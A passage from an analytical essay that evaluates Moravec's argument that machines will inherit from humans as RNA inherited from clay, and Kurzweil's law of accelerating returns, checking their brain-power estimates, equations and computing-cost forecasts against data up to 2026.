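A clay crystal grows in layers from minerals dissolved in water. Georgia Tech's *Clays and the Origin of Life* summarises Cairns-Smith's hypothesis that each new layer copies the flaws and the pattern of electric charge in the layer below. If the crystal breaks, the pieces keep growing with the same pattern. In porous sandstone, loose clay washes away and very dense clay blocks the water that feeds it, so clay of intermediate density spreads. Organic molecules stick to clay and some may help it grow, so clays that gather or make those molecules spread more.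 In this hypothesis, one of the molecules, RNA, eventually becomes able to copy itself. It stores information far more efficiently than clay does, and eventually no longer needs clay.

In this theory, clay supported RNA for a while, as a scaffold supports a stone arch until the arch can stand alone (the comparison is Cairns-Smith's), but RNA was not a modified form of clay. That made the theory useful to Moravec, since robots aren't modified human bodies either.

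The evidence for clay genes is poor. Cairns-Smith acknowledged that he had no hard evidence, according to The Christian Science Monitor. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry accepted that clay crystals multiply, but said that nobody had convincingly demonstrated heredity in them and doubted that clay could become complex enough to give rise to RNA. Tyler's *A. G. Cairns-Smith* reprints their verdict along with several more favorable ones. *Life's Crystal Code* reports that other scientists discount the idea because life today shows no sign of an inorganic origin.

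Some laboratory experiments have used other materials in place of clay. *Test of Cairns-Smith's 'crystals-as-genes' hypothesis* (2007) describes an experiment on plates of potassium hydrogen phthalate, a crystal chosen because it suited a well-defined test. Erik Winfree's group at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) grew crystals from DNA tiles. Winfree concluded that Cairns-Smith's principles were sound, but Caltech's *Researchers Demonstrate Possible Primitive Mechanism of Chemical Info Self-Replication* adds that his team had not demonstrated the whole theory and that the theory never gained widespread support. Researchers still study clay itself, partly because it has been found on Mars and in meteorites, and Kloprogge and Hartman (2022) review the experiments in *Clays and the Origin of Life*. But clay could have helped the first organic molecules form without ever having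 been a gene.

Moravec's argument does not depend on the clay theory. The physicist Paul Davies thought that theory had very little experimental support, but he still called the basic principle of genetic takeover sound. Many biologists think that early life kept its genes in RNA and that DNA replaced it later, which is a better candidate for a real takeover. However, RNA and DNA are chemically similar, and cells can copy a sequence from one to the other letter by letter. Replacing cells with factories would be a much larger step. With one probable example and one doubtful one, nobody can say how often something replaces the carrier of heredity that supported it, or how many possible successors failed.

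### What machines would need

For the analogy to hold, machines need heredity, the ability to maintain and reproduce themselves, and independence from people.

Heredity is the easiest requirement for machines to meet. Moravec (1998) pointed out in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that each customer's copy of a speech program is "born" fully educated, whereas every animal has to learn for itself. Digital copying is also far more accurate than copying in clay.

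Self-maintenance is much harder. A program can copy itself onto another computer in seconds, but it can't make the computer. That takes a chip factory, along with mines, chemical plants, power stations and the people who run them. Robots already do some of this work, but to meet Moravec's condition they would have to do all of it, including repairing one another.

Researchers dispute whether even human culture can become independent of genes. *Cultural transmission and the evolution of human behaviour*, a paper discussed in On Memetics' *An argument against the possibility of a memetic takeover*, uses the Price equation to argue that cultural evolution does not become independent of genetic evolution. In a preprint, Waring and a co-author argue that human inheritance is shifting from DNA to culture because culture can adapt faster. A culture that ruins its human carriers tends to disappear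 with them, so genes keep some hold on culture as long as people carry it. Moravec's argument requires more than either paper considers, because he predicts that people will stop carrying culture, and this depends on the mines and factories.

### How much computing a brain does

To estimate when machines would take over, Moravec needed to know how powerful a computer would have to be to match a brain. He measured computer power in MIPS (millions of instructions per second). He began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understand it well and robot vision programs do a similar job.

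The retina watches about a million small patches of the image and checks each one for edges or motion about ten times a second. An efficient program needs about 100 instructions for each check. So a computer doing the retina's job needs

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1,000,000,000 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

In *Rise of the Robots*, a 2008 Scientific American article, Moravec used weight to scale up from the retina's 1,000 MIPS to the whole brain. The brain weighs 1,500 grams, 75,000 times as much as the retina's 0.02 grams of processing circuitry. That gives 75 million MIPS, which he rounded to 100 million. The 1998 paper reached the same total by comparing volumes.

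The result depends heavily on whether one scales by size or by number of neurons. The 1998 paper gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000. Scaling by neurons would give 1 million MIPS, a hundredth of Moravec's estimate, but this lower figure isn't clearly better because most cells in the retina only sense light. The true figure could also be much higher. Moravec's total allows 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he admitted was probably too few to simulate a real one. He was assuming that efficient programs could reproduce what groups of neurons achieve together, but programmers know what that is for the retina and not for most of the brain.

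Moravec checked his brain estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer would need about 16,000 instructions to examine each position, so Deep Blue was equivalent at chess to a computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, so he took this as support for the estimate. But he had no separate measurement of that fraction, and if the brain estimate had been ten times higher, a fraction of 1/300 would have sounded just as plausible.

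Still, if computers double in power every two years, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of a hundred moves the date by only about thirteen years. The estimate is therefore good enough to place the date in this century, provided that the doubling continues and that computing power is what machines lack.

### Robots as animals

Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, described four generations of general-purpose robot, each lasting about a decade. The first would have the brainpower of a reptile and follow fixed programs. The second, mammal-like, would learn from reward and punishment. The third, primate-like, would rehearse tasks in a simulation of their surroundings, and the fourth, with human brainpower, would reason. He called this a "loose parallel" with evolution. By the early 2000s, in *Robots: Re-Evolving Mind*, he was calling it a "strong parallel", on the grounds that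 the largest nervous systems had doubled in size every fifteen million years and robot controllers were doubling in power every year or two.

Moravec's own numbers don't show a steady rate on the biological side. The table combines the computing power he assigned to each animal in 2008 with the time the preface to *Robot* gives for our ancestors to reach each stage. The starting point is an insect-like creature with about 100 MIPS. The last column is calculated from the other two.

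| Stage reached | Computing power (MIPS) | Time since previous stage (million years) | Average doubling time (million years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 20,000 | 300 | 39 |
| Mouse | 100,000 | 150 | 65 |
| Monkey | 5,000,000 | 70 | 12 |
| Human | 100,000,000 | 50 | 12 |

These rough figures suggest a slow and uneven rise followed by a faster one. They cover only the lineage that led to humans. Insects have been evolving over the same period, and their brains are still small.

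The robot side of the parallel adds no independent evidence, because its stages are based on the growth in computing power. Moravec (1998) explained in the preface that he got the even schedule by matching each animal's brain to steadily rising computer power. In the 1994 version, each generation has about thirty times the power of the one before.

Machines haven't gained their abilities in the order animals did. Animals could see and move for hundreds of millions of years before humans did algebra, while computers proved theorems long before they could reliably pick up a block. Moravec gave a good explanation for this. Evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to perfect seeing and moving, but abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, so people do it badly and machines can catch up easily. He expected reasoning programs to develop separately and later join the robots in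 the fourth generation. That may yet happen, but it would be a merger of two industries, which has no counterpart in animal evolution.

### The computing curve

The 1998 paper plots how much computing $1,000 would buy from 1900 onwards. Mechanical calculators improved a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940, and electronic computers a millionfold between 1940 and 1980. The doubling time was two years after World War II, 18 months in the 1980s and about 12 months in the late 1990s. Moore's law, which describes the number of transistors on a chip, covers only the later part of this curve. Kurzweil extended the curve much further into the future. Moravec expected 100 million MIPS in home computers before 2030.

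Moravec also explained why the curve had lasted. In the mid-1970s, engineers had published detailed arguments that chips could not shrink much further. Research laboratories already had solutions, and companies paid to develop them once the need became urgent. This makes the curve partly an explained trend in Popper's sense. The trend depends on a supply of untried ideas and enough money to develop them, and he could not show that the supply would last.

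By Moravec's own figures, progress slowed, although he had thought the graph hinted at still shorter doubling times to come. *Power and Presence* (Moravec 1998) put personal computers at over 100 MIPS in 1997, and his 2008 article put home computers at about 10,000 MIPS. A hundredfold rise in eleven years is a doubling about every 20 months.

His hardware date was right anyway, because it left room for a slowdown. In January 2025 Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, at $1,999, or roughly $1,000 in 1998 money. Its rated peak is about 105 trillion arithmetic operations per second, very close to the 100 million MIPS (100 trillion instructions per second) in his forecast 27 years earlier. The comparison isn't exact, because the units differ slightly, the card reaches its peak only on work that splits into thousands of similar pieces, and the price doesn't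 include the computer it has to go in.

Memory has not kept pace with speed. Moravec counted one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, which comes to 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte for each MIPS. He wrote that the ratio of memory to speed had stayed constant throughout the history of computing. The Nvidia card has 32,000 megabytes, about a three-thousandth of what he thought a brain needed. The ratio had held for fifty years, and no one could have predicted from the curve for speed that it would break down.

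### Software and robots up to late 2026

Moravec believed that machine intelligence improves as fast as researchers get faster hardware. His own history shows that it also depends on how much people choose to spend on AI, which the curve of computing power per dollar does not measure. Between 1960 and 1990, general computer power grew a hundred thousandfold, but a typical AI program still ran on about 1 MIPS because research groups kept moving to cheaper machines.

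In 1998 Moravec thought it unlikely that anyone would tie up a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to develop one "ersatz-human" when millions of real people were available. Companies now spend far more than that to train a single system, because they can sell it to millions of users. His 1978 article came closer to what happened. It called for someone to invest billions of dollars in hardware for one humanlike machine, a proposal he described as implausible in 1998.

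Moravec expected large computers at the factory to learn from huge sets of examples under human supervision, and companies to copy what they learned into many cheaper machines. This is broadly how companies build AI systems today, though many of the copies run in data centres.

Machines have not gained abilities in the order Moravec expected. In 1998 he compared human skills to a landscape slowly flooding as machines improve. Arithmetic was in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving were in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction were the highest peaks. By late 2026 AI systems converse fluently, write software and solve research problems in mathematics. Conversation, which belongs near one of the peaks, came well before hand-eye coordination.

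Moravec's predictions have been weakest on physical robots. In the preface to *Robot* he admitted that the household robots he had hoped for in 1988 did not exist, because the early industrial machines had not attracted customers. He then predicted factory vehicles that could navigate unmapped areas by about 2000, home vacuum robots by 2005 and multipurpose "universal" robots by 2010. Seegrid, which he co-founded, had sold its first dozen factory robots by late 2007, and vacuum cleaners that map a home are now common. He moved his date for universal robots to 2020 in the early 2000s and back to "perhaps" 2010 in 2008, but a robot that does most simple chores still isn't an ordinary household product.

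| Moravec's forecast | His date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware with the speed of a brain for about $1,000 | 2020s | Reached, by his estimate of the brain |
| Memory to match | 2020s | Far short |
| Universal robots for simple chores | 2010, then 2020, then 2010 again | Not an ordinary product |
| Robots with human intellectual abilities | 2040 | Still open |

The gap between the hardware and the robots bears on an old criticism of Moravec's argument. In *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review of *Mind Children* for The New Yorker, Leithauser (1989) complained that Moravec assumed the mind is a kind of machine and passed over the dispute about whether some human activity is permanently closed to machines. Moravec answered with a test in 2008. If he was wrong, robots would fail to acquire some animal or human skill even after they had enough computing power to match the whole brain.

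By Moravec's measure, 20,000 MIPS should be enough for a lizard-like robot that can do almost any simple chore, and computers passed that level long ago. The absence of such a robot doesn't prove that brains contain something computers lack. Robots may not have good enough hands, or enough examples to learn from, since there is far more text available than recordings of people doing chores. Moravec could also say that his estimate of the brain's computing power was too low, but if he could raise it after every disappointment, it could never be tested. The simplest conclusion is that computing power is necessary but not sufficient.

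### Which part could be a law

The parallel compares two histories, and the curve is a trend whose doubling time has already changed direction once, so neither is a law.

Moravec's takeover argument comes closer to a law, because he could state it in a general form. It would then hold that a new carrier of heredity replaces the old one supporting it whenever the new one copies itself, improves faster and can survive alone. This claim predicts what would happen in cases nobody has seen. But it may be false, because two carriers that can both survive alone might coexist, as bacteria and animals do. Adding the condition that the new carrier outcompetes the old one for something both need would make the claim true, but only because that condition nearly includes replacement. Like Elgin and Sober's principle about fitter traits, the amended claim could not be used to identify the winner in advance.

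### The argument from competition

Moravec's best defence rests on speed and economic incentives, not on comparisons with clay or lizards. *Power and Presence* estimates that the capacity of computers has grown about ten million times faster than that of nervous systems did. A machine a million times weaker than a brain catches up in about twenty doublings, or forty years at the post-war rate, while human brains hardly evolve at all. In his synopsis of *Robot*, Moravec wrote that each advance would bring competitive advantages and wealth, and that intelligent machines were therefore "a near-term inevitability", barring cataclysms. A company that automates can undercut one that doesn't, so machines could replace people even if nobody wanted that result.

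Moravec's argument is a strong reason to expect machines to keep improving and to take over a great deal of work. It gives the trend a cause that doesn't depend on any one technology. But selection favours whatever leaves more copies, so fast improvement helps only if it improves something that copying depends on. Plant breeders have changed wheat in the past century far more than evolution has changed farmers, but wheat has not replaced farmers, because it needs them to sow it. Machines are in a similar position as long as people build and pay for them.

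A defender of Moravec could point out that horses also depended on people and lost their jobs to cars and tractors. That is a fair warning about employment, where machines can replace people in paid work. But horses were replaced because their owners could buy something better, and in this case people are the owners. To replace people as the carriers of culture, machines would also have to run the whole chain from mine to chip factory, and people would have to be unable or unwilling to stop them. Competition might bring about both conditions, but Moravec didn't show that it must.

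Moravec's plans for the future make the second condition look like a political question. In the 1994 talk, robot companies on Earth remain under human law. Voters tax them, customers decide which ones survive, and designers build the law into the machines' characters. Anyone who wants to become an unrestricted robot has to leave the planet. Only machines in space, beyond the reach of taxes and voters, redesign themselves freely and compete until Darwinian selection is the "final arbiter". Moravec thought the future belonged to those machines, but in his account they reach space because people on Earth decide to let them go.

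## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and its derivation

Moravec compared two histories and extended a curve. Kurzweil goes further, claiming that a single law governs both histories and carries evolution from genes, through technology, to machines more intelligent than people. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) states this law in a series of clauses that amount to five claims.

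1. Evolution uses the more capable methods from one stage to create the next. This positive feedback makes the rate of progress rise exponentially, and the "order" of the information in the process rises as well.
2. The "returns" of the process, such as its speed or cost-effectiveness, also rise exponentially.
3. As a process becomes more effective, it attracts more resources, so the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially.
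4. Biological evolution is one such process. Technological evolution is another, and it is "a continuation of" the first.
5. Any one method, or paradigm, gives exponential growth until it reaches its limits. A new paradigm then takes over and the growth continues.

The fourth claim joins biology to technology. It is historically true, because evolution produced people and people make tools. But one process can grow out of another without following the same law. For example, a company that starts in a university laboratory may continue the laboratory's research, but nobody would predict its profits from the laboratory's budget. Even if biological evolution sped up exponentially, that alone would not be a reason to expect technology to do the same.

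Kurzweil's later books changed the evidence he gave for the law and then its scope. He recalls in *Kurzweil Responds* (2011) that *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and the 2001 essay drew criticism that Moore's law would end, that software was not keeping up with hardware, and that the brain was too complicated. He wrote *The Singularity Is Near* to answer these criticisms. Its second chapter has charts of exponential growth in memory chips, hard drives, internet hosts and citations in nanotechnology. The LessWrong post *review of kurzweil the singularity is near* suggests he may have cherry-picked, since many technologies have not improved in this way. Airliners, for example, fly no faster than they did in the 1960s.

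In 2001 Kurzweil applied the law to all of technology and to "any true evolutionary process". In the introduction to *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he makes a narrower claim, that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. This version avoids the problem of the airliners, but it also leaves out genes, so it can't connect biology with technology. Only the wider version, which he republished almost word for word in *celebrating* (2020), an anniversary selection of his essays, would answer the objection.

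### Twenty thousand years of progress

The most quoted consequence of the law is that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress, at the rate of the year 2001. Kurzweil gets there by assuming that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If each decade counts at the rate it reaches by its end, the first contains 10 × 2 = 20 years of progress, the second 40 and the tenth 10,240, for a total of 20,460. (With a smoothly rising rate, the total is about 14,800.)

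The arithmetic is fine, but a "year of progress" needs a measure of progress, and Kurzweil's only measure is how long a "paradigm shift" takes. His own remarks about these shifts don't fit a doubling every decade. He says that around the year 1000 a shift took a century or two. At one shift every 150 years, nine centuries would contain six. He also says that the nineteenth century saw more change than the nine centuries before it, and that the first twenty years of the twentieth saw more than all of the nineteenth. That implies more than six shifts between 1900 and 1920, or at least one every three years or so.

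But "a few years" is also Kurzweil's figure for a shift in 2001. On these numbers, progress had hardly accelerated since 1920, whereas doubling every decade would have made it about 250 times faster. Kurzweil could reply that the later shifts were bigger, or that many of them happened at the same time, but he would need a way to measure the size of a shift to show this.

### Whether anyone can measure "order"

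The first claim is that order increases. In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, Kurzweil defines order as information that fits a purpose, and measures it by how well the information fits. Doubling the length of a recording of radiation from space adds data but no order. Order also isn't the same as complexity, because a theory that unites several older ones is simpler than they were and fits its purpose better. The purpose is survival in the evolution of life, and making money in a program that evolves stock market strategies.

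One can sometimes measure order when the purpose stays fixed. For computers, the natural measure is calculations per dollar. But that is also one of the "returns" whose growth the law should explain, so explaining the growth by rising order would be circular. Lenski's bacteria are a better case because researchers can measure how well they are adapted to conditions in their flasks. Their adaptation improved more and more slowly, whereas the law predicts that improvement should speed up.

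No common scale measures both biological and technological progress. Nobody can say how many calculations per dollar equal a given improvement in a fish's chance of survival. Even within biology, "how well" may give only a ranking, just as a cook can put three knives in order of sharpness but can't say that one is twice as sharp as another. A ranking isn't enough to establish exponential growth, which makes sense only for quantities that can double.

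Kurzweil also writes that a crisis such as an asteroid strike temporarily increases chaos but eventually deepens the order that evolution creates. It is hard to think of an event that would count against the law if a mass extinction counts in its favour.

### The two equations

The 2001 essay includes a mathematical model, which Kurzweil applies to computing. *V* is computing power per unit of cost, *W* is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers, and *t* is time. He makes two assumptions. Computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, because better computers help engineers to design the next ones:

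$$V = C_1 W, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = C_2 V$$

*C*₁ and *C*₂ are constants. Putting the first equation into the second gives

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = kW, \quad k = C_1 C_2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad W = W_0 e^{kt}$$

This equation also describes a savings account, which earns interest in proportion to its balance. If *k* is 0.1 a year, knowledge and computing power both double every 6.9 years.

*W*₀ is the knowledge that exists at the start. Kurzweil's own equation starts knowledge at zero, which leaves no computing power to produce more, so knowledge never grows. Adding *W*₀ fixes this, but the model then begins with technology already under way and can't describe how a species without technology first develops it.

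Kurzweil then adds spending on computation, *N*, and assumes that it grows exponentially at a rate *r*. New knowledge now depends on the power of each machine multiplied by the amount spent on machines. With spending set to 1 at the start,

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = k e^{rt} W$$

Dividing by *W* shows that knowledge has a growth rate of *ke*^(*rt*), which itself rises exponentially. Adding up that rate from time zero gives

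$$W = W_0 \exp\left[\frac{k}{r}\left(e^{rt} - 1\right)\right]$$

This is a double exponential, and it has a simple property. Whenever spending doubles, the doubling time of computing power halves.

Kurzweil's essay instead gives computing power as *C*ₐ(*C*ᵦ^(*C*꜀*t*))^(*C*𝒹*t*), which simplifies to a constant raised to a multiple of *t*², because raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents. Its growth rate therefore rises linearly, not exponentially. The error matters little, because the correct solution to his equation does have the exponentially rising growth rate he wanted.

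### What goes into the equations

Kurzweil derives exponential growth by assuming that the rate at which new knowledge is produced is proportional to computing power. Better computers plausibly help people design better computers, but this does not show that doubling computing power exactly doubles that rate. If the rate less than doubles, growth is slower than exponential, a case that economists have studied closely.

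Changing the other assumption gives a different curve again. Kurzweil calls it conservative to make power proportional to knowledge, because real innovations multiply one another. A better circuit and a better processor design each raise speed by some factor, and the factors combine. Suppose he is right, and each unit of knowledge multiplies computing power by a fixed amount, so that *V* = *e*^*W* in suitable units. Then, leaving spending constant,

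$$\frac{dV}{dt} = V\frac{dW}{dt} = C_2 V^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = \frac{V_0}{1 - C_2 V_0 t}$$

This is hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil insists that the word "singularity" is a metaphor and that his singularity involves no infinite rates. But his model gives an infinite rate when it uses his own description of how innovation works. The type of curve therefore depends on the "conservative" assumption.

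Kurzweil's figures can also be used to test the model that includes spending. He reports that computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every year around 2000. In the model, the growth rate is proportional to spending, so annual spending on computation should have tripled. It grew far more than that, from a small trade in office and census machines to a worldwide industry. A defender could count only the computation that engineers used to design computers, but that must have grown even faster, since hardly anyone in 1910 used calculating machines to design calculating machines. The most likely explanation is that each dollar of computation came to yield less new knowledge. If so, *C*₂ was falling all along, and the proportionality that the result depends on did not hold.

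None of the quantities in the model refers to genes, selection or drift. To apply it to life, one would have to replace *W* with something like the useful information in genomes and *V* with the speed of adaptation, then show that each drives the other in proportion. Kurzweil does give biological examples of feedback. He says that DNA gave evolution a reliable record of its earlier results, and that organs such as the brain could evolve quickly once the Cambrian explosion had settled the basic body plans of animals. It is quite plausible that evolution sometimes changes the conditions for later evolution in this way, but a few examples without rates don't give an equation. Kimura's formula for the spread of a new variant contains the population size and the variant's advantage, but no term that grows because earlier variants succeeded.

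### The chart of 49 machines

Kurzweil says he trusts his models for theoretical reasons and because they match twentieth-century data. The main data are a chart of 49 well-known calculators and computers, from the electromechanical machines of the early US censuses to the personal computers of the 1990s. It plots how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation, on a scale where steady exponential growth makes a straight line. The points curve upwards because the doubling time shrank, from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to one year by the time he wrote.

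He fitted this formula to the points:

$$\text{calculations per second for } \$1{,}000 = 10^{\,6 \times 3.4^{(\text{year} - 1900)/100} \,-\, 11}$$

The table gives the values and doubling times that follow from it. The last row was a forecast.

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 (one every 28 hours) | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
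| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 11 million billion | 11 months |

The upward curve did not last. Kurzweil's 2024 book describes a new chart of the best machines from 1939 to 2023 as a roughly straight line. He also reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as it had when *The Singularity Is Near* came out in 2005. That is a doubling every sixteen months for about eighteen years. The 2001 formula predicts a 220,000-fold rise between 2005 and 2023, about twenty times the reported increase.

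By Kurzweil's own count, the doubling time rose from twelve months to sixteen, although it should have kept falling under the third clause of the law. In the model, only a cut in spending could have lengthened it, but spending on computing rose.

The graphics card that met Moravec's hardware forecast falls well short of Kurzweil's. Kurzweil estimated that the brain has 100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 connections making 200 calculations a second. That comes to 20 million billion calculations per second, or 200 times Moravec's figure. He expected $1,000 to buy that much around 2023. The card, released in January 2025 at roughly that price after adjusting for inflation, has a rated peak about 190 times lower. (Neural networks can use cruder arithmetic, which the card does faster, so the practical gap is smaller.) At a doubling every sixteen months, a 190-fold increase takes about ten years.

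An error of ten years is not large in a forecast of this kind. The exponential has held for more than eighty years across several kinds of machine, which is remarkable and a good reason to take forecasts of cheaper computing seriously. But it is a "regular" exponential in one family of products, without the extra acceleration that distinguished Kurzweil's law from an extended Moore's law.

### One S-curve after another

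Kurzweil accepts that every paradigm follows an S-curve and runs out. Computing had already gone through electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes and discrete transistors before it reached integrated circuits, and he expected a sixth paradigm to follow. In his account, as the old method nears its limit, companies fund research into a replacement, which has often found buyers in some niche by then. Around 1960, for example, engineers could not shrink vacuum tubes any further and keep the vacuum, but transistors were already selling in portable radios.

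That is a real mechanism, and it fits the history of computing. But a chain of S-curves adds up to an exponential only if the limits keep multiplying. Suppose a new paradigm arrives every twenty years. Limits of 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 produce roughly exponential growth, while limits of 100, 200 and 300 produce something closer to a straight line. If the third paradigm never arrives, progress stops at the second limit. The fifth clause depends on the limits continuing to multiply.

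Aircraft show how the chain can break. Jets replaced propellers, as one would expect from the clause, and the supersonic Concorde looked like the next step. But Concorde was expensive to run and made its last flight in 2003, and no faster airliner has replaced it. Money and demand can support the search for a successor, but physics or cost may rule one out.

The sixth paradigm also did not arrive as Kurzweil described it. In 2001 he expected Moore's law to end by 2019 at the latest, and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to take over. The processor on the 2025 graphics card is still a silicon integrated circuit. Computing got much cheaper anyway, so this doesn't count heavily against him, but nobody could have used the law to predict which technology would produce the gains.

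Critics often compare exponential growth to rabbits in Australia, which multiplied until they ran short of food and space. Kurzweil replies that evolution draws on two "relatively unbounded" resources: the order it has already built up, and the chaos of its surroundings, which supplies new variations. He accepts that matter and energy limit computation, but doesn't expect anyone to approach that limit this century. He doesn't list money as a resource, although the third clause depends on it. Spending on computers can outgrow the rest of the economy only until it takes up most of the economy. After that, the second level of exponential growth can continue only if the whole economy grows exponentially at the same pace.

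### Allen and Greaves

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued in MIT's *Technology Review* that the singularity was a very long way off. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post, reprints long extracts from their article and Kurzweil's answer.

Allen and Greaves wrote that the law of accelerating returns is a claim that past rates of progress predict future ones, not a physical law, and that such laws "will work until they don't". Kurzweil answered that most scientific laws aren't physical laws in this sense either, but emerge from large numbers of smaller events. His example was thermodynamics, whose laws describe a gas very precisely even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule. He said the overall path of technology is likewise predictable, even though individual projects are not.

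This is Kurzweil's best argument for calling his generalisation a law, and it is partly right, because large numbers do smooth out accidents. An insurance company can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones, but the estimate holds only while people go on cooking, smoking and wiring their houses as before. Averaging over thousands of projects could explain why the computing curve is so smooth. It doesn't explain why the curve should keep climbing at a given rate, and the rate has changed.

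Physicists can also derive how a gas will behave from assumptions about its molecules, then test the result on as many gases as they like. Nobody has derived the doubling time of computing from assumptions about engineers and their projects. Kurzweil's model starts from the totals, *V* and *W*, and doesn't include individual projects.

Kurzweil answered the objection that his law will work until it doesn't by saying that Allen had confused a single paradigm with the longer path of computing. Vacuum tubes stopped shrinking, but computing continued to advance. His reply meets the objection for the four past paradigms, but for the fifth, integrated circuits, he assumes that a successor will continue the growth, which is what Allen and Greaves were questioning.

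Their other argument was that software couldn't bring about the singularity by 2045 unless programmers first gained a deep scientific understanding of human cognition, and that such research doesn't speed up on schedule. In a passage quoted in *Existential risk from AI*, a page of reading notes, they described advances as irregular, with unpredictable insights interrupting long stretches of slow laboratory work. They also proposed a "complexity brake", meaning that the more deeply scientists study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) reprints the passage in which they say that the brain gets harder to understand as people learn more about it.

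Kurzweil had granted in 2001 that hardware alone would not be enough. On complexity, he answered that the genome contains the design of the brain and compresses to only tens of millions of bytes. A brain has some 100 trillion connections, so most of its structure must be repetition, including about a billion similar pattern recognisers in the cortex. This limits how much design information the brain can have inherited, but a short design can still be very hard to find, just as a thief may never guess a twelve-character password.

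Later developments count against Allen and Greaves's argument about software. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* identifies three routes to human-level software in their argument: understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating it, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Companies took a version of the third route to build the AI systems that now write software and solve research problems in mathematics. They trained large networks on enormous amounts of text, without the theory of cognition that Allen and Greaves thought necessary.

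Kurzweil expected most from a different route, copying the brain's methods from detailed scans, eventually with robots the size of blood cells travelling through its capillaries by about 2030. But he also made a good forecast in 2001, that computers would be able to read on their own by the second decade of the century and could then work through the world's literature. This forecast owed little to his equations, which have no variable for software. The complexity brake may still be right about rates, since it is the claim that each discovery makes the next one more expensive, and his own figures on spending give reason to suspect the same.

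### Open and closed evolution

At a symposium in 2000, Kurzweil limited the law of accelerating returns to evolution in open systems. He was replying to the molecular biologist Gunther Stent, and *Information Technology Symposium* (2000) records his side of the exchange. Kurzweil agreed with Stent that the second law of thermodynamics, which says that disorder in a closed system does not decrease, has little relevance to the coming century. He said that evolution simulated on a computer accelerates and then levels off, because the program has only a limited amount of "chaos" to draw on. Evolution on earth, he argued, is open and can use all the chaos in its surroundings, and technology will one day be able to use the chaos beyond the earth as well.

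Stating this condition improves the law, but it is hard to say how open a system must be. Lenski's flasks, which get the same medium every day, are about as closed as living evolution gets. On Kurzweil's account, fitness in them should have accelerated and then levelled off. Instead, its rise slowed but continued. Nobody has a measure of chaos that would show whether the earth has enough to keep progress accelerating for another century. If the only sign that a system is open is that its progress hasn't levelled off, no observation could show the law to be wrong.

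Kurzweil also infers too much from openness. In his longer statement of the law, he argues that evolution is not a closed system, that it draws on outside chaos and builds on its own order, and that order "therefore" increases exponentially. He is right that evolution is not a closed system, so thermodynamics does not forbid it. But an open system may gain order quickly, slowly or not at all. The moon is also an open system, and it has received sunlight for as long as the earth has without producing anything alive. To show that life on earth gained order exponentially, Kurzweil has to rely on the dates of the major steps in its history.

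## Curves drawn from the first cells to the computer

Kurzweil's chart "Countdown to Singularity" plots the dates of milestones from the origin of life to the computer age. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) describes the result as a "reasonably straight line", with biological evolution leading directly into human technology. Other writers have fitted formulas to similar lists of milestones. If the line is real, it is better evidence for a common law than Kurzweil's equations, because the dates would connect biology with technology.

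### What the line means

Kurzweil plots how long ago each milestone happened against the time until the next one. He puts two billion years between the origin of life and the first complex cells, and fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. Both axes are logarithmic, with each step multiplying the number of years by ten. On an ordinary scale, everything since the first primates would fit into about the last fiftieth of the chart.

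The points lie close to a diagonal, so the gap after each milestone is a fixed share, roughly half, of the time between that milestone and the present. The next milestone came about 500 million years after one that happened a billion years ago, and about 500 years after one that happened a thousand years ago.

Kurzweil calls this exponential growth, but the gaps don't shrink exponentially. If they had shrunk that way from two billion years to 14 years over the history of life, they would have halved about every 150 million years. The gap 150 million years ago would then have been 28 years, which means several major steps in evolution every century in the time of the dinosaurs.

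Korotayev (2018) points out in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* that the curve in Kurzweil's chart is hyperbolic, not exponential. A few pages after the chart, Kurzweil prints a hyperbola to explain what mathematicians mean by a singularity, and Korotayev is surprised that Kurzweil didn't notice it was the same curve. So even if the chart is sound, it is evidence against an exponential law.

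### A town where nothing speeds up

In a hypothetical town, exactly one noteworthy thing has happened every year since 1000. One chronicler writes the town's history in 1800 and another in 2000. Each picks six events, and both pick events that are closer together near their own time.

| Years before writing | Chronicler in 1800 picks | Chronicler in 2000 picks | Years to next event on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
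| 800 | 1000 | 1200 | 400 |
| 400 | 1400 | 1600 | 200 |
| 200 | 1600 | 1800 | 100 |
| 100 | 1700 | 1900 | 50 |
| 50 | 1750 | 1950 | 25 |
| 25 | 1775 | 1975 | – |

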